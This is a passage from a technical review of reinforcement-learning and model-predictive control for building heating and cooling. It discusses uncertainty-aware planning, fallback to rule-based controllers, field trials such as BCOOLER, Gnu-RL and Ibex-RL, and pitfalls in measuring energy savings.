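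One remedy is to tighten the limits when the model's predictions are uncertain. Di Natale and colleagues did this in a Brazilian hospital's surgery centre, where the temperature had to stay below 21 °C. They modelled each of three rooms with a Gaussian process fitted to about 275 measurements. As in BCOOLER's safety layer, the margin grows with the uncertainty of the prediction, but here it is part of the planner's optimisation. With a standard deviation of 0.3 °C and a margin of two standard deviations, the planner must keep the predicted temperature below 20.4 °C. This does not protect against large errors in predictions whose estimated uncertainty is small.

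Tightening the limits can also leave the planner with no valid plan. In the 2022 circuit, random hourly errors of 0.45 °C grow to about 0.75 °C over a day. If the comfort band is 21–24 °C and the planner stays two standard deviations (1.5 °C) inside each limit, both limits move to 22.5 °C, which leaves no room for any plan.

A strict limit also fails when the building is already too cold, and a very large penalty can then cause an overreaction. If the house is at 18 °C, the 2022 model predicts that reaching 20 °C within an hour takes about 23 kW, twice the power needed to hold 20 °C. The planner will therefore run all the heating at full power, including an inefficient backup heater.

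Di Natale and colleagues saw such an overreaction in a lecture hall in Lausanne. Their controller predicted temperatures directly from past sequences of measurements. On one day in May 2021, the hall's temperature went outside its comfort limits at about 4:00 and 9:00, and the controller's response overheated the hall later that morning. A robust version, which planned for a range of possible disturbances, avoided this on another day that month, though the weather may have contributed to the difference. Softening the limits and restricting how quickly the heating can increase would also reduce such overreactions, but the room would take longer to recover.

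### MB²C and its ensemble

MB²C uses its weighted ensemble of five networks to reduce model error. The table shows how much simulated experience each controller needed before its results stopped improving, and how often, on average, it let conditions leave the comfort range in January and July in Fresno and Chicago.

| Controller | Experience needed | Time outside the comfort range |
|---|---|---|
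| Rules | None | 1.5% |
| Earlier model-based controller | 3.3 years | 2.0% |
| PPO | 14.3 years | 0.3% |
| MB²C | 1.4 years | 0.7% |

MB²C used 10.65% less energy than the rule-based controller, and about as much as PPO. The earlier model-based controller saved 2.4%. Replacing its single network with an ensemble added 3.3 percentage points to the saving, and improving the search added another 4.9. MB²C learned much faster than PPO, but PPO had fewer comfort violations in three of the four tests.

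MB²C needed about six months of data to outperform the rules. For a real building, Ding and colleagues suggest retraining it every week on only the latest two months of data, but they did not limit the data this way when they measured how quickly it learned. They also gave it perfect forecasts of weather and occupancy.

A more basic weakness is that the ensemble weights each network by how well it predicted the effects of recent actions, which may have been ordinary. If the planner considers an unusual one, all five networks may be wrong. MB²C does not measure how much they disagree, and it has no rule for returning control to the old controller.

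### CLUE and its fallback

*A Safe and Data-efficient Model-based Reinforcement Learning System for HVAC Control* (Ding, An and colleagues, 2024) added such a rule after testing whether more data would make it unnecessary. An ensemble of the same kind, trained on more than three years of simulated records, had an average error of 0.29 °C, but 2.1% of its predictions were wrong by more than 2 °C. These large errors usually came one after another, which makes replanning every 15 minutes less helpful because the next prediction is likely to be bad too.

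Their controller, CLUE, replaces the ensemble with a Gaussian process and uses its uncertainty to screen plans. At each step, it works as follows:

1. The program generates 1,000 candidate plans and predicts their results.
2. It discards every plan whose first action has an uncertainty above a threshold.
3. If no plan remains, the building's rule-based controller chooses the action.
4. Otherwise, the program combines the remaining plans, giving more weight to those with high predicted reward and low uncertainty.

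For the last step, it scores each plan by

$$\sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{t}\,\big(r_t - \lambda\,\sigma_t\big)$$

where $H$ is the number of steps in the plan, $\sigma_t$ is the uncertainty and $\lambda$, set to 0.01, determines how much uncertainty counts against a plan.

An engineer chooses the largest acceptable prediction error, such as 0.5 °C. The program then searches a week of records for the uncertainty threshold that best separates larger errors from smaller ones. The threshold was 0.3 in Pittsburgh and 1.0 in Tucson, so the same uncertainty value can indicate different prediction errors in different buildings.

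CLUE needed only seven days of data from the building it controlled, while the ensemble controller needed 50 days to outperform the rules and 300 to reach its best performance. But the seven days do not include the data Ding and colleagues had already used to tune the Gaussian process, which covered a full year from each of several reference buildings. That approach is reasonable if similar buildings have good records.

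The team tested CLUE in a simulated five-zone office in Pittsburgh, Tucson and New York. On average, CLUE had 12.07% fewer comfort violations and slightly higher energy use than the ensemble controller, which had trained on 3.4 years of data. Lowering the uncertainty threshold in Pittsburgh reduced violations by about a seventh and raised energy use by less than 1%.

One winter day shows how the fallback helped. Without it, the model overestimated how much heat the room stored, switched the heating off too early in the evening and then underestimated how much heat was needed to recover. The room was too cold for 135 minutes. With the fallback, the old rule-based controller took over for two steps that evening and prevented the episode. Over the day, it controlled 26 of the 85 steps shown, or about 30%.

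In July, the warning system caught nearly all errors above 1 °C in Pittsburgh and Tucson, but about 95% of its warnings were false alarms. In Pittsburgh in January, when a missed warning could leave people cold, it missed about a third of these errors. The rule for handing back control also checks only the first step of each plan, so it may not react to a problem that develops over several hours. The team has not tested CLUE in a real building.

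### When something changes the building's response

In a 2018 comparison by Nagy and colleagues, the model-based agent's network gave acceptable predictions after a week and almost perfect ones after about 20 days. With cheaper electricity at night, this agent cut costs by 10.6%, almost as much as model predictive control with a perfect model. The model-free agent saved 8.0% and caused more than twice as much discomfort. When the team changed the temperature setpoint, the model-based agent adapted quickly, while the model-free agent was still adjusting when the setpoint changed again.

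The ranking reversed when the team activated a backup controller that switched the heat pump on or off whenever the room left the comfort range. Near the limits, the agent's command no longer determined what the heat pump did. The network never learned to predict these overrides accurately, so the planner kept issuing bad commands and the backup controller ended up regulating the temperature. The model-free agent learned a good policy under the same conditions.

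This failure seems avoidable if the program records what the heat pump actually did, as it must with any safety layer. But real equipment often overrides commands without reporting it, so the problem is likely to occur outside simulation too.

### What Google's building data can show

Goldfeder and colleagues released Google's Smart Buildings dataset, which covers 11 buildings in North America over six years, although no building has data for all six. The records contain only the actions of the existing controllers, so researchers can use them to test a learned model's forecasts of normal operation but not its predictions about other actions.

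A complicated neural network may offer little advantage for forecasting alone. *UrbanAI 2025 Challenge* (2025) compared linear models with Transformers, the type of neural network behind chatbots, on long-range temperature forecasts for smart buildings. Carefully designed linear models competed well with the Transformers and were easier to interpret.

*Online Identification Can Replace a Floor-Plan Prior on Unseen Buildings* (2026), which builds on Google's suite, also uses a simple model, but in simulated buildings. The model, developed for the Smart Buildings Challenge contest, is linear and has six coefficients for each zone. To follow changes in the building, the program updates the coefficients every five minutes and gives older measurements less weight, so a week-old measurement counts about 36% as much as a new one. But the program calculates the heat supplied to each zone from its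 own commands, so a stuck valve in a real building would mislead it in much the same way as the backup controller misled Nagy's agent. These results are therefore weak evidence of how well such models predict the effects of new actions in real buildings.

### Does planning reduce the risk or move it?

Planning reduces unsafe exploration because an agent with a reasonable model can predict that a house will get cold without heating, so it doesn't have to leave the heating off on a freezing night to learn this. In Nagy and colleagues' test with a constant electricity price, the model-based agent's discomfort penalty was about a tenth of the model-free agent's. Most of the model-free agent's penalty came from early exploration.

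The remaining risk comes from errors in the model, which can last longer than the mistakes caused by random exploration. Those mistakes are scattered and become rarer as the agent learns, whereas a model that underestimates heat loss can cause the same mistake every cold night until someone corrects it. Overestimating heat loss can also persist, because the planner then avoids long pauses in heating and collects little of the data that would show the house stays warm enough during them. That error wastes energy but is unlikely to cause complaints, so people may not notice it.

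For an agent that has to learn in an occupied building, this seems a good trade-off, because engineers can test a model before occupants get cold. Calculating the heat demand at −5 °C with both Indiana models would have shown within minutes that they disagreed. PPO's low violation rate suggests that the advantage is much smaller over a model-free agent that has already trained in a simulator. That agent also depends on a model, and its owner has to trust that the simulator represented the building accurately.

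## Model-free agents in real buildings

Few teams have let a learning agent run a real building. Khabbazi and colleagues found 2,892 papers on MPC and reinforcement learning for HVAC, of which only 104 described field tests. Between 14 and 16 of those tested reinforcement learning, depending on how one counts two papers that tried both methods. Only 23 of the 206 tests in the review used learning agents. The first in a commercial building was at an Iowa research station in 2006, and the next was in 2016. Three of the 23 tests were in homes, one in a test room in Leuven and two that lasted five days each.

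### Why reported savings can mislead

Khabbazi and colleagues judged that 71% of the field demonstrations used protocols that may give unreliable results. They looked in particular at how long the new controller ran, what the team compared it with, and how much of the building it controlled. In the other 29%, cost savings averaged 16% in homes and 13% in commercial buildings. These averages combine MPC with reinforcement learning, and most of the tests used MPC.

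The review gives long tests more weight. If one controller saves 40% over five days and another saves 10% over 95 days, the simple average is 25%, but the average weighted by duration is 11.5%. Short tests are unreliable because ordinary changes in weather and occupancy can be as large as the saving. In *From Data to Valves*, Ali, Rehman and colleagues (2026) estimated that measuring a 10% saving in a hotel to within half its size would take about four weeks, and a 5% saving about four months, even at 68% confidence.

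Because the weather never repeats exactly, teams either compare the new and old controllers over weeks with different weather or simulate what the old controller would have done, which adds the simulator's errors. Some teams have no proper comparison. A Swiss team reported that a deep Q-learning agent reduced energy use by 44%, but Silvestri, Coraci and colleagues (2024), in *Real building implementation of a deep reinforcement learning controller*, object that the test in the real building had no benchmark.

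A less obvious error is to control one room and measure only that room's energy, which can overstate the saving. Suppose that, for each degree of temperature difference, 45 W flows between a room and the outdoors and 90 W between the room and its neighbours. In winter, a new controller lets the room cool by 1 °C. The room now loses 45 W less to the outdoors and draws 90 W more from its neighbours, so its own heating falls by 135 W. The neighbouring rooms need 90 W more heating to stay at the same temperature, so the whole building saves only 45 W, a third of the saving measured in the room.

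Khabbazi and Kircher (2026), in *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings*, derived a general formula for this error. When energy prices change slowly and are the same for every room, it simplifies to

$$\frac{\text{overestimate}}{\text{true saving}} = \frac{\alpha_{12}}{\alpha_{10}}$$

where $\alpha_{12}$ is the heat flow per degree between the room and its neighbours, and $\alpha_{10}$ is the flow per degree between the room and the outdoors. They simulated a building in Indiana during five cold days, with the new controller running a quarter of the floor area. The heating cost for that quarter fell from $10.17 to $8.34, an apparent saving of 18%. Heating the rest cost $1.21 more, so the true saving was $0.62, or about 1.5% of the whole building's bill. In a room with no outside walls, $\alpha_{10}$ is zero and the entire apparent saving is heat taken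 from next door.

Only 34 of the review's 80 papers on commercial buildings controlled a whole building, and none of the other 46 explicitly accounted for heat flow between rooms. Ignoring this flow can also hide a saving, because a room that the new controller keeps warmer than before heats its neighbours, and its own meter records the extra energy. Correcting the figures requires an estimate of how easily heat passes between rooms, which is hard to obtain, and the correction formula does not apply to reductions in peak demand.

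### Agents trained in a simulator

Silvestri and colleagues tested SAC in one 23 m² office near Zurich in July and August 2023. One or two people used the office, which was cooled by chilled water running through pipes in the ceiling (a thermally activated building system). Every five minutes, the agent chose how far to open the water valve. Its task was to keep the office at 22–24 °C from 7:00 to 21:00 every day except Sunday, with as little cooling as possible.

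The team trained thirty agents with different settings in simulation and chose the best. The simulation used a thermal circuit with one heat store for the room and one for the ceiling, fitted to 15 days of records from the previous summer. The circuit's typical error in a later test week was 0.59 °C, and it missed sharp temperature rises in the late afternoon, which probably came from lights and appliances. Each agent trained on the summer of 2022 thirty times, equal to about seven and a half years of operation.

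In simulation, this agent used 12% to 51% less energy than three rule-based controllers. An MPC with a perfect model and perfect forecasts used about 29% less energy than the agent at similar comfort, but the team did not test MPC in the office.

The baseline in the office was better than most. It was the best of three sets of rules in simulation, and it cooled the room before dawn to prepare for the day. Compared with these rules, the agent that ran from 1 to 19 July reduced temperature violations by 69% and cooling by 9%. The supply water temperature then fell from 19 °C to 18 °C, which raised the ceiling's cooling power from about 600 W to 750 W. Retrained agents that ran from 23 July to 21 August reduced violations by 68% but used more cooling than the rules. Over the whole trial, the team reports 68% fewer violations and no extra energy use.

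The July result is more convincing because the agent and the rules had the same cooling power. Even so, the rules ran for only six days, from 24 to 29 June. The team tried to correct for weather by multiplying each day's violations and cooling by

$$\eta_d = \frac{\text{average outdoor temperature}}{\text{that day's temperature}} \times \frac{\text{average sunshine}}{\text{that day's sunshine}}$$

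On a day with average temperature and half the average sunshine, this doubles both figures. A real room responds to sunshine in a more complicated way, and one cloudy day among the six could noticeably change the comparison. The difference in comfort is large enough that the agent probably controlled temperature better. The energy result is too uncertain to show a saving or a loss.

The trial also covered only one room and did not correct for heat exchanged with neighbouring rooms. On 16 August, the occupants opened the door to a room at about 22 °C, and the office temperature dropped sharply. The agent closed the valve, a sensible response to an event that the thermal circuit did not include. But the drop shows how much the adjacent room could cool the office.

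The agent ran on a remote computer, which had to send a changing signal every 30 seconds to keep control. If the signal stopped, the building's default controller took over. The team excluded days with 2.5 hours or more of lost connection, which became more common towards the end. This is reasonable for judging the policy, but those days would also matter to an owner. On three hot days in August, the office was about 0.5 °C too warm at the end of the working day even though the valve was almost fully open, so the ceiling's cooling power was the limit rather than the agent. Mitsubishi Electric, which makes HVAC equipment, partly funded the study, and one of its researchers co-wrote the paper.

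An agent failed more clearly at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California. Guo, Ham and colleagues (2025), in *Designing reinforcement learning algorithms for building HVAC control*, ran a deep Q-network in a 60 m² test room set up as an office. Heated mannequins and injected carbon dioxide simulated the body heat and breath of six workers, so the agent's mistakes could not make anyone uncomfortable.

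The agent chose between two positions for the outdoor air damper, 20% open and fully open, and two chilled-water temperatures, 6.7 and 10 °C. The team had planned to give it more choices but found that this made it too hard to train. Even with four combinations, results varied between training runs. The agent trained in a simulator with a typical temperature error of 0.54 °C, repeating four days chosen to cover a wide range of temperatures.

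Between August and October 2023, the agent ran for nine days and a rule-based controller for 22. On days with an average outdoor temperature below 24 °C, the agent used 16.8% less energy than the rule-based controller, after a correction for temperature. It cooled the room with outdoor air for much of the day and used warmer chilled water, which lets the chiller run more efficiently. The extra outdoor air also lowered the carbon dioxide level. But during working hours the rule-based controller kept the damper at 20% and set the water to 6.7 °C whatever the weather. A rule that opened the damper whenever the outdoor air was cool enough would have achieved part of the saving.

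Only two of the agent's nine days were hot, and on those days it had almost no energy advantage. On one of them, it started the morning with outdoor air and 10 °C water. The room overheated as the day became hotter, and the agent kept the same water temperature when it should have lowered it. After an hour, a separate safety program closed the damper to its minimum and lowered the water temperature.

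A weak comfort penalty does not explain this. One degree outside the comfort band for an hour counted as much as 10 kWh of electricity, and the equipment rarely used more than 1 kWh in an hour. Guo and colleagues suggest three other explanations:

- The training days may have included too little hot weather.
- The simulator may rarely have produced the conditions that occurred. Once the room overheats, warmer air returns to the cooling coil, which then needs colder water to reach its target.
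- The agent may not have finished learning, since its training was unstable even with four choices.

The team could not determine which explanation was right. In a later simulation with 48 combinations, the deep Q-network needed about 300 training rounds to find a good policy. DDPG, which can choose any value within a range, needed fewer than 40. This makes the third explanation plausible, but DDPG has not been through the same hot-day test in the real room.

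Matthew Kerr and Bianca Howard at Columbia University tested the effect of simulator errors more directly by introducing them on purpose. They built four EnergyPlus models of one test house, varying the insulation and air leakage so that heat losses differed by roughly 30%, and trained a deep Q-learning agent on each. All four agents kept the real house within 1 °C of the setpoint, although they had learned different control strategies.

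The Columbia result is good evidence that an agent can tolerate a wrong estimate of heat loss when its only task is to hold a temperature. If the house cools faster than expected, the agent measures the drop and adds heat. However, an ordinary thermostat can hold a similar range, and Columbia reports no energy use, baseline or test length. The Berkeley and Columbia results are compatible if an inaccurate simulator does less harm than one that leaves out an important situation.

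### Learning on a working chiller plant

DeepMind and Google had no accurate simulator for their trials with Trane, a supplier of building management systems, so their agent learned from the real equipment. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) tested BCOOLER, the agent with the predictive safety layer, for three months at each of two sites. One was a plant that produced chilled water for several university buildings, and the other served a complex with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic.

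Every five minutes, BCOOLER chose 12 settings, such as the chilled-water temperature and the number of pumps to run. It worked as follows:

1. The program generated up to 100,000 combinations that respected 59 rules about allowed settings.
2. Ten neural networks predicted each combination's energy use over the next 15 minutes, along with 24 measurements that had to stay within limits.
3. The safety layer removed every combination that might break a limit, using the networks' disagreement as its measure of uncertainty.
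4. In 95% of steps, it chose the combination with the lowest predicted energy use, after adding a penalty for disagreement between the networks.
5. In the other 5%, it favoured promising combinations on which the networks disagreed, in order to learn from the result.

With 288 decisions a day, this means about 14 exploratory actions on each full day of control. BCOOLER is only partly model-free, because its networks predict how measured temperatures and flows will respond to each action. It has no physics model and does not simulate a sequence of future states.

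The team first trained on less than a year of data collected under Trane's existing rules. This worked badly because the rules had kept many settings constant. The networks could predict energy use well from the weather and the building's cooling load, so their predictions did not depend on the settings, the only things the agent could change. Ordinary measures of prediction error did not reveal the problem.

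The team wrote a few dozen checks, based on engineering knowledge, to test the networks' predictions. For example, running two chillers when one is enough should increase the predicted energy use. The networks improved when the team cut the inputs from 176 measurements to 50 and gave different predictions different inputs, but they still did not learn how the number of condenser pumps affected energy use. The team then discarded the old controller's records and trained only on data that BCOOLER had collected, which was about a tenth as much. The program retrained the networks every day.

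Old records were therefore enough to start training the agent but not to finish. Learned models fitted to steady operation have the same weakness, which exploration in the real buildings helped to overcome here. The team did not test this step separately, so its exact contribution is unknown.

BCOOLER cut energy use by about 9% at one site and 13% at the other. In an unusually careful comparison, BCOOLER and Trane's rules controlled each plant on alternate days. The team ignored the first two hours after every switch and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. Trane had tuned its rules before the trials, so BCOOLER might save more at an average plant.

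Some of the savings came from a better balance between the cooling towers and the chillers. BCOOLER often ran the towers harder to produce colder water, which increased their power use but reduced the chillers' power use by more. It also compensated for badly calibrated sensors. If a chiller's own sensor read 1.1 °C higher than the sensor in the shared pipe, the agent learned to raise that chiller's setpoint by the same amount. This helps only if the shared sensor is accurate.

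Savings were smaller in hot weather with high cooling demand, when the equipment was close to full power and the agent had fewer useful choices. Savings increased during the trial, but the weather became milder and the team fixed software faults in the same months, so the increase does not prove that the agent was improving with experience.

The comfort evidence is less direct. BCOOLER kept its measurements within their limits about as often as the old rules did, but these were mostly limits on the plant. The agent's reward also counted only the plant's energy, although warmer chilled water can make fans elsewhere in the buildings use more energy to cool the same rooms. Employees of DeepMind, Google and Trane wrote the paper, so all three companies had an interest in a good result.

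### Handing control back

Trane's rules controlled the plant by default. BCOOLER could send recommendations at any time, but the plant accepted them only after an operator turned on a switch. Control returned automatically to the rules if no combination passed the safety layer or if BCOOLER broke a limit by more than an agreed amount. Either company could also turn BCOOLER off, and Trane then had to turn it on again by hand.

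These handovers sometimes revealed faults in the rules. Facility managers could easily recognise an unacceptable situation but had never had to write down every rule in advance. Some of their rules contradicted each other, which left the agent with no permitted action. In other cases, the old controller was taking actions that BCOOLER's rules prohibited, so the team worked with Trane to relax them.

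Decisions with long-lasting effects were also a problem. A chiller could not switch on and off more than once every two hours, but BCOOLER predicted only 15 minutes ahead. The team therefore wrote separate rules to choose how many chillers to run and left the remaining settings to the agent. Part of the saving may have come from those rules.

Luo and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning avoids the work of building and maintaining a detailed physics model. In these trials, engineers instead spent their time choosing measurements, checking sensors, writing limits and testing what the networks had learned. A checklist from the first site made data checks at the second much quicker, but the team concluded that no standard algorithm would have worked without major changes. The trials are good evidence that such an agent can save energy, but much weaker evidence that it saves engineering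 time.

### Learning without taking control

The hotel system of Ali and colleagues is designed to reduce that work by learning on a small computer in each building. The computer suggests positions for the chilled-water valves on air handlers and room fan units. Since 19 September 2026, a version of SAC has run this way on 104 units in one hotel. It operates only in "shadow", where the program records the agent's suggestions while the existing controller moves the valves, so the trial has no energy or comfort results yet.

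The first version trained in a simulator that used the hotel's records, looking up the most similar past moments for each situation. Like other models fitted to ordinary records, the simulator sometimes got the direction of an effect wrong, associating an open valve with a hot room. In tests of this method at a second hotel, opening the valve appeared to reduce energy use on 26 of 45 units, although the original records showed the opposite.

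The team has designed a second version that needs no simulator. Each night, it updates its policy from recorded measurements and valve movements, then tests the new policy on records not used for training. A penalty keeps the new policy close to the current one. In a replay of 60 days of records, an earlier design without these corrections drifted 49 to 90 percentage points from the existing controller's valve positions. In a building, an error that large could have closed a valve that should have been almost fully open.

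Fixed rules would limit the damage if the agent took control. A valve could move by at most 10 percentage points every five minutes, so fully opening a closed valve would take at least 50 minutes. This limit would prevent sudden changes, but it would also slow the response when a room heats up quickly. The system would also stop the agent automatically after too many comfort violations.

Shadow operation has already revealed problems at no risk to guests. The agent's suggestions tend to switch the room units' valves between extreme positions. The units' fans were off in 23% of recorded steps, although the training data had treated them as always on. The energy meter also needed repair. But shadow operation cannot show what would have happened if a valve had followed the agent's suggestion. The same limit applies to the nightly learner, because every action recorded during shadow operation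 comes from the old controller.

Three of the four authors work for Citigroup, Alibaba Cloud and Ernst & Young. The paper declares no commercial interest, but it calls the system "production-grade" and credits two diagrams to an "EEAI technical deck", which suggests that a product may exist. The paper also states clearly that only a trial with the agent in control can establish savings.

### Which agents explored around people

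The trials differ most in where the agents made their early mistakes.

| Agent | Building | Training before taking control | Exploration in the building |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, Silvestri and colleagues | Occupied office | Simulator fitted to 15 days of records | None reported |
| Deep Q-network, Guo and colleagues | Test room with mannequins | Simulator fitted to summer records | None reported |
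| Deep Q-learning, Columbia University | Test house | Four deliberately different simulators | None reported |
| BCOOLER, Luo and colleagues | Occupied university and mixed-use buildings | Records from the old controller | 5% of decisions, with daily retraining |
| SAC, Ali and colleagues | Occupied hotel | Simulator built from the hotel's records | None, because the agent has not taken control |

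Only BCOOLER explored while people were using the buildings. The batch-learning agent in the university building did not explore. The main earlier exception is the Leuven agent, which learned during live operation.

BCOOLER's exploration was also much safer than random heating in a house would be. It tried only settings that its networks predicted would stay within the limits, and engineers were watching. The settings affected water in a central plant, and the pipes and air handlers between the plant and the rooms could reduce the effect of a brief mistake, so a poor choice was likely to waste electricity before anyone felt uncomfortable. An agent that controls a heat pump in a small house has less of this protection. None of these five trials tested an agent that explored by changing the temperature of rooms where people lived or worked.

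## Trials of model-based control and direct comparisons in real buildings

Exploration is easiest to arrange where nobody lives or works. Model-based control had an early success on a Google server floor, where Lazic and Boutilier let their controller vary the cooling for three hours before it began to plan. Teams working in homes and offices have mostly had to start from data recorded under the old controller.

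### Three hours on a server floor

The floor had dozens of air handlers, each with a fan and a water valve. Every 30 seconds, the controller adjusted all of them to keep the air in front of the servers near a target temperature and to maintain the pressure difference that moves cool air through the racks. Its model was linear:

$$x_t = \sum_{k=1}^{5}\big(A_k\,x_{t-k} + B_k\,u_{t-k}\big) + C\,d_{t-1}$$

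Here $x$ contains the temperatures and pressures, $u$ the fan speeds and valve positions, and $d$ the servers' power use and the temperature of the incoming water. The sum covers the last five steps, or two and a half minutes.

Three hours provide only 360 steps, but each step supplied many examples of the same relationship because the team assumed that each sensor responds only to nearby equipment and that similar positions along the aisles respond alike. The second assumption depends on a repeating layout, which a house doesn't have.

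The team then fitted the same model to three data sets and let each version control the floor for about a day. The costs below combine fan power and water use on the study's own scale and cover only the times when temperature and pressure were close to their targets.

| Data used to fit the model | Amount | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Random changes within safe limits | 3 hours | 110.2 |
| Records of the existing controllers | 1 week | 117.9 |
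| Actions that the learner's current model rated best | 3 hours | 140.4 |

Three hours of deliberate exploration therefore did better than 56 times as much data from normal operation. The gap ranged from 3% to 11%, depending on the server load and the water temperature. PEARL's designers put it at 10%, near the top of that range.

The last row shows a risk for any learner that always follows its current best plan. The model in that row cost 27% more than the model trained on random changes, though both had three hours of data. Each result comes from a single day, but the ranking was the same in all four combinations of load and water temperature.

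The comparison with the existing controllers is less clear. Each of these ran one air handler independently, so some handlers could do very little while others ran at full capacity. With the same temperature target, the learned controller's dollar cost was 6% lower. When it directly regulated the air in front of the servers, which allowed slightly warmer operation, the cost was about 9% lower.

The learned controller's advantage reached 31% when the servers were heavily loaded and the water was warmer, but the old controllers had the lower cost on the study's scale when the servers were less busy and the water was cool. A one-day test cannot establish the learned controller's average saving over a year, which would depend on how busy the servers were.

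### A conference room in June

Chen and colleagues used Gnu-RL to cool a 20 m² campus conference room from 5 to 25 June 2019. Every 15 minutes, it chose how much cool air to supply. The room's existing controller often missed its temperature target, so the team trained Gnu-RL to imitate the controller's behaviour on 20 days from the summer of 2017 when it had performed reasonably well.

In the first week, Gnu-RL cooled the room before meetings but overshot the target. In the second week it stopped overshooting but supplied too little cooling, and by the end of the trial it held the temperature reasonably well. The early overshoot surprised the team because Gnu-RL had imitated the old controller closely in tests on stored records. A low imitation error is therefore only weak evidence that a controller will perform well in its first days in a real room.

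Gnu-RL used 82.8 kWh of cooling, 16.7% less than the estimated 99.4 kWh for the old controller. Its typical temperature error during occupied hours was about 0.6 °C, compared with 1.3 °C and 1.5 °C under the old controller in the two previous Junes on record.

The comfort result is more convincing than the energy result. The old controller did not run during the trial, so the team estimated its cooling energy use from June 2017 and June 2018, correcting for weather and duration. It used 169.4 kWh in June 2017 and 130.7 kWh in June 2018, although June 2018 was warmer. If both figures cover the whole month, scaling them to three weeks gives about 119 and 91 kWh. Before any weather correction, Gnu-RL would then have saved 30% compared with 2017 and about 10% compared with 2018.

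Gnu-RL also had the meeting schedule and a count of the people in the room, neither of which the old controller used. The old controller cooled the room from 6 a.m. to 10 p.m. every day, so a simple rule that cooled it only for meetings could have achieved part of the saving. Some of the cooling may also have come from the rooms next door, because the trial covered one room in a larger building.

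Hot water was probably leaking into a heating coil that should have been closed, which warmed the supply air whenever the airflow was low, and the occupancy sensor miscounted people. Gnu-RL improved despite these faults, which is some evidence that a simple linear model can cope with ordinary defects.

### A hospital, a lecture hall and an apartment

Di Natale and colleagues, at the Swiss research institutes EPFL and Empa, compared three approaches, each of which they had run in a different building. One was a Gaussian-process MPC that kept three rooms in the eye department of a Brazilian surgery centre below 21 °C for four days.

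The lecture hall in Lausanne used data-enabled predictive control (DeePC), which plans directly from recorded sequences without fitting a model. Suppose that in one recorded hour without heating, a room went from 10 to 8 °C above the outdoor temperature, and that in another hour with 10 kW of heating it went from 10 to 9.4 °C above. Half of each record, added together, gives a prediction for an hour with 5 kW: the room will end 8.7 °C above the outdoor temperature. In general, the method writes

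$$\begin{bmatrix} u \\ y \end{bmatrix} = H\,g$$

where each column of $H$ holds one recorded stretch of heating $u$ and temperature $y$, and $g$ contains the share of each stretch. In the example both shares are one half. For a linear system, every possible stretch of behaviour has this form, provided the records vary enough.

To make sure they did, the controller added random changes to its commands while it ran the hall, and planned its actions so the temperature limits would hold despite these changes. Such deliberate exploration is rare in a building in regular use. The controller also kept adding new measurements to $H$. It performed consistently over 20 days with outdoor temperatures from 15 to 29 °C. Salzmann and Jones (2023), in *Adaptive Data-Driven Prediction in a Building Control Hierarchy*, used a related method in the same hall to adjust its electricity use for a Swiss programme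 that helps balance the power grid.

In the apartment, in the Swiss town of Dübendorf, a model-free agent opened and closed the valves of heating panels in one bedroom's ceiling. The agent used TD3, a version of DDPG with two critics. An ordinary on/off thermostat controlled the heating in an almost identical bedroom on the other side of the living room, so both controllers faced the same weather.

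| | Hospital | Lecture hall | Apartment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller | MPC with Gaussian processes | DeePC | TD3 |
| Data points | 794 | 192 | Nearly 100,000 |
| Computing before operation | 15 seconds to 2 minutes per fit | None | A few days, including tuning |
| Computing per decision | Up to about 20 seconds | Under a second | Almost none |

These figures do not directly measure how much data each method needs. The 100,000 apartment measurements were used to train the physically consistent neural network that served as the agent's simulator, not the agent itself. The 794 hospital points came from 31 days of cleaned records, which contain over 4,400 points at one reading every ten minutes.

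The difference in scale is still large. Building sensors usually take readings every 5 to 15 minutes, so 192 points would cover between 16 hours and two days, while 100,000 would cover between about one and three years. An owner who wants to install a controller this winter could collect 192 points in time, but not 100,000.

The agent used less energy than the thermostat by keeping its bedroom close to the lower temperature limit. It also learned to heat the room before the limits tightened, without receiving forecasts. Both predictive controllers needed weather forecasts, and the one in the hospital also needed estimates of the heat from people and equipment, which are harder to obtain. When the agent's connection failed for a few hours, default controllers took over.

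Di Natale and colleagues judged the agent the weakest of the three methods at respecting limits and handling unfamiliar conditions. Their judgement seems reasonable, but it is based on general experience rather than a controlled test, because no two of the methods ran in the same building.

### Two controllers in the Indiana house

Mulayim and colleagues ran both MPC and a learning controller called Ibex-RL in one occupied house, and they describe the trial as the first such comparison. Both controllers planned with the same kind of thermal circuit model, so the trial compared two ways of fitting and adjusting a model. Because neither was model-free, it provides no evidence about how SAC or PPO would have performed there.

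Under the baseline, the heat pump's own controls followed a constant setpoint. The baseline and the MPC alternated during the winter of 2022–23, and Ibex-RL ran from 23 January to 23 February 2025. The team counted only days on which a single controller had run for at least 20 hours, and excluded Ibex-RL days with communication problems. That left 65 days for the baseline and 23 each for the MPC and Ibex-RL.

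To compare days with different weather, the team fitted a straight line to each controller's daily electricity use $E$:

$$E \approx \beta\,(\bar{T}_{out} - 9.8\,^{\circ}\text{C})$$

Here $\bar{T}_{out}$ is the day's average outdoor temperature. The slope $\beta$ was −5.25 kWh per degree for the baseline, −4.29 for the MPC and −4.14 for Ibex-RL. On a day averaging −5 °C, the lines give about 78, 63 and 61 kWh.

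A controller can score well on this measure just by keeping the house colder. The team therefore repeated the analysis using the difference between outdoor and indoor temperature instead of outdoor temperature alone. Brackets in the table give 95% confidence intervals.

| | Baseline | MPC | Ibex-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saving, adjusted for outdoor temperature | – | 18.1% (4.4 to 30.9%) | 20.9% (2.6 to 38.4%) |
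| Saving, adjusted for indoor temperature too | – | 11.3% (7.3 to 15.2%) | 8.0% (4.1 to 11.9%) |
| Average indoor temperature | 19.9 °C | 19.1 °C | 18.3 °C |
| Average PPD | 7.3% | 9.9% | 13.5% |
| Highest PPD | 21.8% | 24.7% | 29.2% |

Both controllers saved energy by either measure, but there was no reliable difference between them on either one. When the comparison used only outdoor temperature, Ibex-RL saved 2.8 percentage points more than the MPC, with an interval from 20 points less to 25 points more. After the adjustment for indoor temperature, the MPC saved 3.2 points more than Ibex-RL, with an interval from 2.3 points less to 8.8 points more.

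Colder rooms account for much of Ibex-RL's saving. For a day averaging −5 °C, the team's second set of lines gives 77 kWh for the baseline and 63 kWh for Ibex-RL, each at its own average indoor temperature. Lowering the baseline thermostat by 1.6 °C, to Ibex-RL's average, would have reduced the 77 kWh to 69 kWh, achieving more than half of that day's saving.

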